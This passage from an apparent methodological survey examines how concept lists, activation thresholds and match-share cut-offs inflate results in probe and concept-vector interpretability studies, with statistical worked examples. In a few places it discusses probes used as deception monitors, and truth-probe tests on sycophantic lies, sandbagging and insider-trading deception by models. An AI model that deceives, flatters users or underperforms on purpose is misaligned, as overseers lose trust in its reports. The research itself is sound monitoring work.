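The shared part cancels, leaving a smaller difference that is harder to estimate. Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors converge more slowly when the two ends of a pair use similar words, and the slowest pairs include loyalty against betrayal and truthfulness against lying. Across all pairs, two vectors that each used eight stories per end had a typical cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories. Yet the eight-story vectors separated held-out stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. A researcher who stops when the AUROC looks good may therefore have a direction that would have been considerably different with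 a different eight stories per end. For closely related concepts, even 128 stories per end may well be too few.

### Two studies of introspection

Concept lists also matter in experiments that inject concept vectors into a model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) adds a concept vector to a Claude model's activations while asking the model whether it detects an injected thought. The success rate depends on which concepts the researcher tries.

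Lindsey used 50 words, including dust, trumpets, secrecy and dirigibles. For each, he recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about {word}" and subtracted the average over 100 baseline words. When he injected the resulting vectors at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The paper opens with more striking examples, such as a vector for text in capitals that the model describes as loud, which Lindsey acknowledges are cherry-picked.

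The 20% figure is useful because the 50 words were chosen without first testing whether they worked. It is still inflated, as usual, by choosing the best layer and strength, and with 50 trials the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 33%. The paper describes the words as randomly selected but doesn't say from what. All 50 are nouns, and a random draw of 50 from an ordinary word list would rarely include xylophones, kaleidoscopes and dirigibles. A random sample supports conclusions only about the list it came from, so the result applies to nouns of roughly this kind.

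Lindsey also tried five more lists of 50 words each: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Opus 4.1 had some success in every category and did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". This might be partly because most of the baseline words are concrete. Subtracting their average leaves every abstract noun with a shared "not a physical object" component, which could make the injection easier to detect. But people and countries differ from the baseline at least as much and did worse, so this can't be the whole explanation. Some of the detection also doesn't require a concept, since random vectors led the model to report an injection in 9 of 100 trials when scaled to the size of a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength in the main comparisons.

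Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, chose concepts by how accurately each model could locate them. Their prompt contains ten labelled positions. They inject a concept's vector at one position or at none, and the model has to name the position or answer "none". After choosing a layer and a strength, they measured each model's accuracy for each concept on a set of calibration prompts, kept the 300 concepts with the highest accuracy, and divided these into sets of 100 for training, validation and testing.

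Accuracy on the test concepts averaged 54% for Qwen3-4B, 44% for Llama-3.1-8B and 66% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. The test prompts shared no candidate tokens with the calibration prompts, so a concept that reached the top 300 by luck in calibration would not keep that advantage in the test. The test accuracy is therefore a fair estimate for concepts that pass this screening.

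It can't be an estimate for concepts in general, because all 100 test concepts had already passed. Let $\pi$ be the share of concepts that the researchers kept. The average over everything they screened is

$$A_{\text{all}} = \pi A_{\text{kept}} + (1-\pi) A_{\text{dropped}}.$$

Suppose Zou and colleagues had screened 1,000 concepts and kept 300, so that $\pi = 0.3$. If the model averaged 54% on the kept concepts, its average over all 1,000 could be as low as 16%, if it never located any of the others, or close to 54%, if it did nearly as well on them. With 3,000 concepts screened, the lower end would be 5%. Splitting the 300 into training and test sets doesn't narrow this range, because the split came after the selection. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures generalisation within the screened pool.

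The screening makes sense for the study's main purpose, which was to find the attention heads that produce a correct report, because nobody can trace the origin of a report that the model doesn't make. In all three models, the researchers found one group of heads that affects whether the model reports an injection and another that helps select the position. They showed this by replacing the heads' outputs, which changed the model's answers. The finding holds for responsive concepts, regardless of what happens with the others.

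The screening causes more trouble for their last question, why models locate some concepts better than others. They compare concepts with higher and lower accuracy, and find that those with higher accuracy produce stronger responses in the first group of heads. But the lower-accuracy concepts also come from the top 300, so concepts that the model never notices are missing. Those may fail for a different reason, such as a vector that represents the word poorly. The narrow range can also hide or weaken a relationship that would be obvious over the full list.

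The control with random directions has a related weakness. Injecting random vectors of the same size gave accuracy below 10%, which shows that size alone isn't enough. But the concepts are the best of a larger set, while the random directions apparently weren't screened. To treat both alike, a researcher would screen as many random directions as concepts, keep the 300 best and test those on new prompts. I expect the concepts would still do much better, but the difference in accuracy would then measure what having a concept adds.

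### The case for a list fixed by rule

A researcher could take every tenth noun from a published frequency list, down to a certain rank, and report results for all of them. Others could then reconstruct the list on their own. The success rate would be calculated over a known set of concepts, and those that did badly couldn't be left out unnoticed. Lindsey's 50 words come closest to this among the five studies, and needed only a sentence explaining where they came from.

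Choosing concepts by a rule still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose the rule. A researcher could also try three word-frequency lists and keep the one with the best results. This is harder to do by accident than dropping a few concepts that gave poor results, and a reader can check for it more easily by applying the same rule to another list. A random sample of nouns will also contain many words like "dirigible" and few concepts that matter for safety. A study can use hand-picked concepts to test whether a monitor for deception works, and add rule-based ones to show how unusual its score is.

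The list should also contain concepts that the researcher expects to fail. Without them, a test that passes everything looks like a success. Scherbakov and colleagues report that all 1,036 of their pairs have at least one verified example in real text, in every model. For each end of a pair they took the 128 highest-scoring texts from a source and had another model judge up to five marked spans in each, and one clear match was enough. If that judge wrongly approved only 2% of texts, a meaningless pair would still have a verified example with a probability of

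$$1 - 0.98^{256} \approx 99\%.$$

The stricter counts are much better evidence. At least 1,025 pairs have 16 or more verified examples in a single source, whereas a 2% error rate would give about five. The 2% is a guess, but it could have been measured by testing fifty meaningless pairs, made by assigning stories to the two ends at random.

Researchers can include meaningful concepts that they expect to fail the test. For a study of emotions in an AI assistant, hunger and physical soreness would be good choices, as would a concept that never appears in the test texts. If none of 20 such concepts passes, the 95% upper limit on the test's false-positive rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 14\%$. If none of 60 passes, the limit is about 5%. These limits assume that the concepts are roughly independent, so they wouldn't hold for 20 varieties of hunger.

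A concept that is expected to fail the test may pass because the expectation was wrong. A model trained on human writing may well represent hunger, for example, and Sofroniew and colleagues presume that it does. The researcher therefore has to write down in advance what a pass would mean. A pass for a randomly assembled pair can only mean that the test is too easy, but a pass for hunger might mean that the model represents hunger, in which case the emotion results would need a different interpretation.

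Sofroniew and colleagues also report a probe that failed but would have passed a more lenient test. They trained it to recognise which of 15 emotions a speaker has, even when the speaker doesn't express it. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy was between 71% and 83% in four of five conditions and 39% in the other, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

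## How activation thresholds and match-share thresholds are set

Every concept on the list needs an activation threshold for the scores and a match-share threshold for the detections. Changing either threshold can make a failed concept count as a finding, even if the model and the probe stay the same.

### Where to put the activation threshold

The simplest rule, which Feldhus and Kopf use for neurons, counts every value above zero as active. Zero is a natural boundary for SAE features and for neurons with a ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, because these units are exactly zero when inactive. It is not a natural boundary for concept vectors. Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SuperActivators*, projected the tokens of photographs onto concept vectors and found that the scores of tokens without the concept were roughly normal and centred on zero at every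 layer. The above-zero rule would therefore count about half of those tokens as active.

A linear classifier has a similar default threshold, an output of 0.5, but the probability this corresponds to depends on the training data. Suppose a well-calibrated probe is trained on equal numbers of passages with and without ambition, then applied to text in which one passage in 1,000 has it. An output of 0.5 now corresponds to a probability of about 0.001 that the passage has ambition, and the output has to reach 0.999 before that probability is 0.5.

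With a top-quantile rule, the researcher decides how often the probe is active. If the threshold is the 99th percentile of all scores, the probe is active on 1% of the texts, even if none of them contains the concept. If 10% of the texts contain the concept, coverage can't exceed 10%.

A fixed false-positive rate works the same way but uses only texts without the concept. The researcher sets the threshold at, say, the 99th percentile of scores on neutral text, then measures coverage on texts with the concept. This is probably the best default for a monitor, because the false-alarm rate on similar neutral text is known in advance. A fear probe calibrated on recipes, for example, will still raise many more false alarms on anxious passages than on recipes.

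The researcher can also choose the threshold with the highest F1 on labelled data, but F1 is hard to interpret without knowing how common the concept is. If a share $\pi$ of the texts contain it, a probe that is active on everything has an F1 of

$$\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

When half the texts contain the concept, that F1 is 0.67, the same as for the example probe in the first section, which had to find 200 passages among 10,000.

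Ranking measures such as AUROC avoid choosing a threshold by averaging over all of them. This makes them good for comparing layers, but they can make a probe look better or worse than it is in use. Suppose that, among texts containing a concept, a quarter score higher than every text without it, and the rest score just like texts without it. The AUROC is $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.625$, which looks poor, although a high threshold would find a quarter of the cases with no false alarms.

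### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, the best-known early method with two explicit cut-offs, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tried to match single units of image classifiers with 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Each unit produces a map of activations over an image, and they set its activation threshold so that the unit exceeded it at 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. They then compared the active regions with the regions labelled with each concept, and called the unit a detector for that concept if the intersection over union (IoU) was above 0.04. If a unit passed for several concepts, they kept only the best match. A layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

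*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the second cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, and points out that even the best units shown as examples reach an IoU of only 0.30. Part of the reason is the first cut-off. If a unit is active on a share $a$ of the image area and the concept covers a share $c$, then

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(a, c)}{\max(a, c)}.$$

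With $a = 0.005$, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the area can't reach an IoU of 0.04, even if all of the unit's active area falls on it. (This is approximate, because Bau and colleagues computed each IoU only on images with labels of the same category.) If the concept covers exactly as much area as the unit's active regions, an IoU of 0.04 requires about 7.7% of the active area to fall on the concept, compared with 0.5% by chance. A unit that just passes in this case is responding to something related to the concept, but "detector" is a generous name for it, because about 92% of its active area falls outside the concept.

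A randomly rotated layer is a better reference point than chance. When Bau and colleagues rotated one layer's activations at random, so that each unit became an arbitrary mixture of the original units, the number of detected concepts fell by 80%. Some arbitrary directions still passed the 0.04 cut-off, but the layer's own units matched many more concepts.

They also report that changing the IoU cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a different scoring method. Later layers had more interpretable neurons at every cut-off tried, except those so high that no neuron passed. Comparisons between layers or networks therefore seem fairly robust, while a statement such as "40% of the neurons are interpretable" means little without the cut-off. *Concept-Monitor* adds that its cut-off has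 to be retuned for each scoring method, so a cut-off can't be carried over from one study to another.

The activation threshold matters more because it changes the labels themselves. Zhou, Bau and colleagues varied it from the top 0.25% of activations to the top 4% in a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). Looser thresholds produced more labels for colours and textures. One unit matched paintings and another matched horses at the strict setting, but the best label for both was the colour brown at looser settings. The method found fewer objects below 0.5%. Zhou and colleagues say they chose a tight threshold to reveal sensitivity to specific concepts.

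Some of this shift follows from the bound on IoU and need not reflect anything about the units. Every pixel in the dataset has one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers 9% of the area on average. With a colour of that size, a unit active on 0.5% of the area can reach an IoU of at most 0.055, while a unit active on 4% can reach 0.44. Loosening the threshold therefore favours large concepts, whatever the unit responds to. The unit may well be sensitive to both horses and brown, and the label reported for it depends on the threshold.

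### Signals among the highest activations

For transformers, Goldberg and colleagues argue that a strict threshold is also more accurate. They computed concept vectors and used them to score every token (in an image, a small patch). Most tokens inside a labelled concept scored in the same range as tokens from items without the concept, but a small group scored much higher. They call these tokens SuperActivators. Their detector counts a concept as present if at least one token in the item scores above a high threshold.

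They compared this with other ways of turning the same token scores into one score per item, which were the average over all tokens, the last token, a random token and a special token that summarises the input. A fifth alternative was to ask the model directly whether the concept was present. For each vector-based method and each concept, they chose the layer and the threshold on validation data and computed F1 on test data. The first version of the paper gives these results for linear classifiers on a Llama model that accepts both images and text:

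| Data | Best alternative | F1 of the alternative | F1 with the highest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (images) | Asking the model | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| COCO (images) | Asking the model | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | Asking the model | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Pascal (images) | Asking the model | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Sarcasm (text) | Summary token | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| iSarcasm (text) | Summary token | 0.91 | 0.92 |
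| GoEmotions (text) | Random token | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The gains on test data range from 1 to 14 points, but some of the alternatives are weak. On the emotion texts, the average over all tokens reached only 0.19, worse than a random token. A concept often occupies only part of an image or text, so averaging dilutes it. The revised paper describes the new detector as equivalent to taking the maximum over tokens, a method that already existed. So the table mainly shows that the maximum is a better summary than the average or the last token.

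The claim that only the highest activations are reliable needs separate evidence. Goldberg and colleagues kept the maximum rule and gradually lowered the threshold to admit more of the tokens labelled with the concept. F1 usually peaked when the top 5% to 10% of these tokens passed. The paper's first version reports an exception for iSarcasm, where F1 peaked at 40%. The threshold made little difference with SAE features, possibly because SAE training already suppresses weak activations.

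This sweep supports the practical advice but is weaker evidence about where the model keeps its information. A maximum over many tokens needs a strict threshold for a purely statistical reason. If 2% of the tokens without a concept exceed the threshold, and an image has 100 tokens that behave independently, the chance of a false alarm is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

This detector would perform badly with a loose threshold even if moderate activations were very informative, because it ignores how many tokens exceed the threshold. To find out whether moderate activations are useful, the researcher would have to train a detector that combines the activations from all tokens and see whether it beats one that uses only the maximum. Averaging over tokens is one crude way to combine them.

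A threshold set on single tokens doesn't transfer to passages, nor does one set on short passages transfer to long ones. If any one token can trigger an alarm, keeping false alarms at 5% for passages of 100 independent tokens would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per token. Neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the actual per-token rate can be higher, but the simplest solution is to calibrate on whole passages of the length the monitor will read.

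### What the top examples leave out

Strong activations may be the best place to detect a concept but a poor basis for describing a unit. Descriptions of neurons and SAE features usually come from the texts on which they are most active, as do the examples shown in papers. The human check in Network Dissection also used only the 15 images with the highest activations. Among units that people could interpret, raters found 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer descriptive. This is good evidence about how well the labels describe the strongest activations, but the check did not test weaker ones.

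La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, sorted each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for the best label in each range separately. A label could combine up to three concepts, such as "black or blue or sky". In ResNet18, an image classifier with ReLU units, 93% of the 128 units they inspected had a generic label in the lowest range, 37% in the second-lowest, and at most 1% in the top three. Generic labels also appeared in every range of untrained networks, so the search seems to return them when there is nothing specific to find.

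These results are a reason not to count every activation above zero. They also show that a high match score can be misleading. Labels for the lowest range had an average IoU of 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest range. Ranking the ranges by IoU would put the least informative one first, because the lowest activations and colours both cover large areas.

Looking only at a unit's top examples leaves out real information from the middle activation ranges. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose, so its top examples would suggest something narrower than it detects. Another had the labels windmill, closet and amusement park in different ranges. Mu and Andreas had earlier found that 31% of neurons responded to unrelated concepts in the highest range. La Rosa and colleagues put the share at about 85% over all five ranges. Some increase is inevitable,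 since unrelated concepts have more chances to appear across five labels than in one, and they warn that these judgements are subjective. Still, it would be risky to conclude from a unit's top examples that it represents only one thing.

In a network without ReLU, activations can also be negative. The generic labels then appeared mostly close to zero, while the most negative activations usually had specific labels. A threshold that selects only high values misses those negative activations. The same applies to a concept vector with a named opposite, where a strongly negative score for fear might be a strong sign of calm.

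Researchers can avoid most of these problems with little effort by printing examples from several parts of the activation range. Ten random examples from just above the threshold are especially useful, because weak detections usually outnumber strong ones and are more likely to be wrong.

### Measuring each neuron in its own units

A single threshold for many neurons is also a problem because a rise of 0.5 is large for a neuron that normally varies by 0.1 and negligible for one that varies by 10. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) therefore measures each neuron's rise against that neuron's ordinary variation. The study covers elements of Python, such as the `for` loop, in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small open model that writes code.

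The method uses three sets of generated prompts. Set A contains `for` loops. Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, for example in a comment or a string. Set C is ordinary code. From set C, Wilam computes each neuron's mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, separately for 20 kinds of position (four types of token in each fifth of the prompt). The reading for neuron $j$ is

$$p_j = \operatorname{mean}_A\!\left(\frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right) - \operatorname{mean}_B\!\left(\frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right).$$

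A value of 2 means the neuron's response to a real loop is two of its usual standard deviations higher than its response to the word alone. The calibrated concept profile is the list of these values for all 147,456 neurons.

To estimate the noise, Wilam generates the prompts twice and compares the two profiles. If their cosine is $\cos$, their distance is

$$d = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos)},$$

and this becomes the unit for all other comparisons. The median cosine was 0.986, so $d$ is about 0.17. A difference between two training checkpoints counts as visible only if it exceeds one such unit. Before reading anything, the method also requires the real profile to be larger than the 95th percentile of profiles from shuffled A and B labels, and larger than differences between two halves of the same set. All 31 language elements tested passed both checks by a factor of at least six.

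The remaining checks show that the result depends heavily on the researcher's choices, and Wilam concludes that the choice of a standard of comparison is part of the measurement. Changing the mix of surrounding code moved the profile by a median of 2.34 noise units, and by less than one unit for only 4 of 188 elements. Computing $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ from fewer kinds of position changed which neurons made the list. The old and new lists overlapped by a median of 73% to 87%, depending on the version. For 78 to 167 of the 169 elements, again depending on the version, this overlap was smaller than the overlap between the lists from two sets of prompts.

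The direction of a trend can depend on the unit of measurement. During training, the profiles of 144 of 169 elements grew when measured in standard deviations, but 148 shrank when measured in raw activations. The two measures disagree because the neurons' ordinary variation also shrank. Concepts would therefore seem to strengthen over training under a threshold of two standard deviations and weaken under a raw threshold.

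The profiles can also be used to find differences that ordinary probes don't show. Linear probes had a median accuracy of 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint and hardly changed afterwards, so their accuracy couldn't show how the model developed. The profile showed that the neurons for `for` in a loop and `for` in a comprehension (a loop written inside an expression) overlap by only about 26%, compared with 5% by chance and 87% for two readings of the same construct. For 14 of 16 elements at the end of pretraining, removing the listed neurons also hurt the model's predictions more than removing random neurons did.

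Despite this calibration, the list itself still comes from a quantile rule, so it always contains the top 5% of neurons (7,373), however weak their response. An untrained network also yields 7,373 neurons per element, and its lists from two sets of prompts overlap by 28%, well above chance. The noise unit is also too small, as Wilam acknowledges, because both sets of prompts use the same eight basic versions of each construct. The study covers only one model and one programming language, in which a parser can label every example correctly, and no such parser exists for a concept like fear.

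### How concept frequency changes match share

A match-share threshold looks like a standard that applies equally to every concept. But match share depends on how often the concept appears in the test texts. If $c$ is coverage, $f$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the share of passages with the concept, then

$$\text{match share} = \frac{c\,\pi}{c\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The example probe from the first section has a coverage of 75% and a false-positive rate of 100 in 9,800, or about 1%. Now keep both rates fixed and change only the frequency of the concept:

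| Passages with the concept | Number per 10,000 | Correct detections | False alarms | Match share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 5,000 | 3,750 | 51 | 99% |
| One in fifty | 200 | 150 | 100 | 60% |
| One in a thousand | 10 | 7.5 | 102 | 7% |

The same probe passes a match-share threshold of 50% on the first two sets of texts and falls far below it on the third. Its AUROC is the same in all three cases, and would be about 0.98 if the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread. A match share of 99% measured on balanced data is correct for that test set, but someone who runs the probe on ordinary conversations may find that 93 of 100 alarms are false.

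A fixed match-share threshold also favours common concepts over rare ones. In a general collection of texts, a mediocre probe for "sport" can pass while a much better probe for "blackmail" fails. One remedy is to require a minimum ratio of coverage to false-positive rate, because this ratio doesn't depend on how common the concept is. For the example probe, it is 73.5. Multiplying the odds that a passage contains the concept by this ratio gives the odds that a detection is correct. If one passage in 1,000 contains the concept, the odds rise from 1 to 999 to 73.5 to 999, so about 7% of detections are correct. Readers can do this calculation for their own texts if a paper reports coverage and the false-positive rate, but not if it reports only match share.

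The calculation assumes that both rates stay the same on new texts, which is plausible only if those texts resemble the old ones apart from how often the concept appears.

For rare concepts, the false-positive rate has to be very low. If the concept appears in one passage in a thousand, the example probe would need a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a twentieth of its current rate, to reach a match share of 60%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.05%, a researcher would need to test about 6,000 independent passages without the concept, even if the probe raised no false alarms. With only a few hundred test passages, a researcher can't tell a good monitor for a rare concept from a nearly useless one.

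### When a language model labels the matches

Another language model usually judges whether each detected passage actually contains the concept, because there can be thousands of features and millions of texts to check. *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (2025), for example, used a multimodal model to judge what share of the images activating a neuron fitted its description, and repeated this at several activation thresholds.

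A judge makes errors in both directions. Let $m$ be the true match share, $s$ the probability that the judge accepts a real match and $e$ the probability that it accepts a false one. The measured match share is

$$\hat m = s\,m + e\,(1 - m).$$

With $s = 0.95$ and $e = 0.05$, a true match share $m$ of 60% is measured as 59%, which is harmless, but 7% is measured as 11%. A probe with no correct detections still gets 5%. A researcher who knows $s$ and $e$ from a sample labelled by people can solve for $m$. But the error rates may differ between concepts, and a judge that is reliable on "mentions a dog" may accept almost anything as "ambition". Feldhus and Kopf raise the related problem that when one opaque model scores descriptions of another, a high score may reflect the judge's own skill at matching patterns instead of a good description.

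The researcher also has to choose the judge, its prompt and how to convert its answers into labels. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how much such choices can affect scientific conclusions in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025). They used 18 language models and several prompts to repeat 37 labelling tasks, such as identifying a text's political position, from 21 social science studies. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups using the resulting 13 million labels, and compared the conclusions with those from the original labels.

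The strongest models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the smallest models for about half, even with plausible settings and no intent to mislead. A researcher who deliberately picked among the tested models and prompts could have reached wrong conclusions far more often. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant result. For 68.3% of the true effects, at least one combination gave a significant result in the opposite direction.

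Differences in prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of error. This is compatible with the finding that a few models and prompt variants are enough to produce almost any result. A choice that makes little difference on average can still give a determined researcher many slightly different results to choose from, and a slight difference is enough to move a result across a nearby cut-off. Error rates approached 70% for p-values close to 0.05. Some of those errors are less serious than they sound, because the study's reference conclusion also depends on whether a p-value is below 0.05. A change from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as an error even though the evidence has hardly changed.

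Baumann and colleagues studied regressions on labelled texts, not probes, so their percentages don't apply directly to match share. But a claim that a fear probe has a higher match share on one model than on another is the same kind of comparison and is vulnerable in the same way. The models they studied are also from 2025 or earlier, and better judges should help, although model performance accounted for only 8% of the explained variation.

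Baumann and colleagues' most useful practical result is that using 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they combined human and machine labels without a correction. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but increased the share of true effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. For a probe, 100 human labels on randomly chosen detections would estimate a match share of 60% to within about 10 points either way, which is precise enough to check whether a judge is badly wrong. Baumann and colleagues also recommend fixing the labelling setup in advance and reporting every setup tried.

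### A small threshold sweep

Suppose a researcher tests 20 concepts on texts of which 20% contain each concept, and requires a match share of 60%. Suppose also that all 20 probes are useless, so that every detection has a 20% chance of being correct, and that the probes are independent. The researcher can count the top 5, 10 or 20 passages as active. The binomial distribution gives the chance of passing by luck:

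| Passages counted as active | One useless probe passes | At least one of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 5.8% | 70% |
| Top 10 | 0.6% | 12% |
| Top 20 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Whichever is best for each concept | 5.9% | 71% |

A researcher who fixes the cut-off at the top 20 for every concept is very unlikely to get a false finding, but one who picks the best cut-off for each concept will probably get at least one. Nearly all of this risk comes from the strictest cut-off, where a false finding requires only three of five passages to match by chance. Choosing the threshold freely is therefore dangerous when using top examples, because the result can then depend on the smallest and noisiest sample.

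Choosing the best of the three cut-offs also inflates the average match share. For a single useless probe, the highest of the three match shares averages 27% instead of 20%. This inflation is modest and a reader might not notice it, but it affects every concept in the table. For a probe with real signal, the inflation would depend on how quickly its match share falls as the threshold loosens.

Suppose the probe for greed is correct on 3 of its top 5 passages, 4 of its top 10 and 5 of its top 20. Its match share is then 60%, 40% or 25%, depending on the cutoff. A paper that reports only the 60% makes the probe look successful. If the paper reports all three with their counts, readers can see that the 60% is based on only five passages, which gives a 95% interval of 15% to 95%. The match share of a good probe usually falls too as weaker activations are included, so the decline alone wouldn't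 prove the probe useless, and readers need the counts to judge it.

The alternative is to choose the threshold on one set of passages and report the result on another. The researcher can still try every threshold on the first set and choose a different one for each concept. They then fix the threshold and have the new passages that score above it labelled. If the greed probe is useless, about 20% of its new detections will be correct, whichever threshold was chosen. If few new passages score above the threshold, the estimate will be imprecise, but it won't be biased upwards.

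Goldberg and colleagues used this procedure to choose both layers and thresholds. In the revision they also tried a single rule for all concepts, setting the threshold at the top 10% of activations on tokens labelled with the concept. With this rule, their detector beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets, and the confidence intervals overlapped on the eighth. Tuning a threshold for each concept therefore can't explain most of the advantage. Few papers on concept probes include this comparison, although it requires no new data and almost no computation.

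## Whether selected findings survive new data and interventions

Testing on new passages corrects for a search over thresholds, concepts and layers. But the new passages usually come from the same source as the old ones and share its peculiarities. A researcher can go further by running the probe on texts from another domain or by changing the activations and observing what the model does, though these two tests support different claims.

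| Test | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out sentences from the same dataset | The score isn't an accident of the training sentences | Whether the probe responds to the concept or to a quirk of the dataset |
| A new domain | The probe responds to something the two domains share | Whether that is the concept, and whether the model uses it |
| Steering (adding the concept vector) | The vector can change behaviour in the expected way, at that layer and strength | Whether the model produces the behaviour this way on its own |
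| Ablation (removing the concept vector) | The model relies on that direction in the tasks tested | Whether the direction carries only this concept |

### Why a new domain is a harder test

In Abdelwahab and colleagues' study, GPT-4o wrote both the training passages and the test passages, imitating the same collection of templates. Suppose that passages with and without ambition differ on average by $c + q_A$, where $c$ is the effect of ambition on the activations and $q_A$ is a habit of the generator, such as putting numbers in ambitious passages. A probe with weights $w$ then separates the two groups by

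$$w \cdot (c + q_A) = w \cdot c + w \cdot q_A.$$

Held-out passages from the same dataset also contain $q_A$, so a probe with $w \cdot c = 0$ can pass the test without responding to ambition. In a new domain the difference is $c + q_B$, so responding to $q_A$ no longer helps. This is probably what happened to Sofroniew and colleagues' probe for unexpressed emotions, which did well on held-out dialogues but picked out ordinary documents with little emotion.

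An older experiment shows that a dataset's quirks can look like convincing evidence of what a neuron represents. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and read the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron in the final layer. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora asked what particular songs mean. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event. The top sentences from novels described people taking documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of something. Each collection alone suggests a clear meaning for the neuron, but the other two contradict it.

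Neuron 221 wasn't unusual, since annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. They also looked at random directions, without knowing whether each set of ten sentences was top-ranked or randomly drawn. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons, 27 of 33 sets for random directions and 4 of 29 randomly drawn sets. Finding a pattern in the top-ranked sentences therefore didn't distinguish neurons from random directions.

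Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the geometry of the activations. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the furthest sentences differ from one collection to the next. We therefore can't infer what a direction represents from what the furthest sentences in one collection have in common.

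The team checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Such trends appeared in 27% of neuron–word pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages. For 5.9% of pairs, the trend had the same direction in both collections, compared with about 3.1% expected if the trends were unrelated. Some trends therefore generalize, but most of those found in one collection don't recur in the other. BERT is an old model and these are single neurons, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current concept vectors, but the advice to test an interpretation on several datasets still applies.

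Researchers can also generate new texts to test a particular description. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe a system that does this for SAE features. For each description, the system writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that shouldn't, scores the description on seven measures, and proposes a revision. After up to four revisions, a revised description ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini.

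These figures are weaker support for revising than they seem, because one original description is compared with up to four revised ones. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time, so a fair comparison would need new prompts.

### Truth probes across domains

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes for truth transfer between domains. Their main collection, FLEED, has true and false statements of five kinds: fictional (for example, it is true that Peter Pan can fly), logical, empirical, ethical and definitional. They added a set of sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise, and an "expectation-inverted" set, in which the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. In the expectation-inverted set, a true statement counts as a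 lie because the user expects a false one. They also used existing tests of insider trading, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and role-played lying.

For Llama-3.3-70B, they tried every fifth layer and ranked the layers by how well a probe trained on one kind of FLEED statement worked on the others. For the best five layers, they compared three kinds of probe and three ways of using the tokens, then tried six strengths of regularisation. They chose logistic regression at layer 33, using the average over all tokens. They made these choices using the same FLEED transfer scores they report, so those scores are somewhat inflated. The sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies were not used to choose the layer or the token positions, so they are the fairer test.

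Probes transferred very well within FLEED. For example, the probe for definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. But on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, the AUROC was only about 0.55. Testing on held-out FLEED statements, or even on a different kind of FLEED statement, would not have revealed this drop.

The failure on expectation-inverted lies is partly due to how the datasets define lying. A probe trained on those lies had an AUROC of 0.28 on FLEED, well below the chance level of 0.5. We would expect this if the probe partly tracks literal truth, because true statements were labeled as lies in its training data. A failed transfer can therefore mean that two datasets define the concept differently, and the researcher has to check this before concluding that the model represents it differently.

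Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on all the domains together, and it did well on all of them. They conclude that general truth directions exist alongside specific ones. But a joint probe can succeed even if the domains share nothing. Let $\delta_d$ be the difference between true and false statements in domain $d$, and suppose that these differences are all at right angles to each other. The sum $w = \sum_d \delta_d$ gives

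$$w \cdot \delta_d = \|\delta_d\|^2 > 0$$

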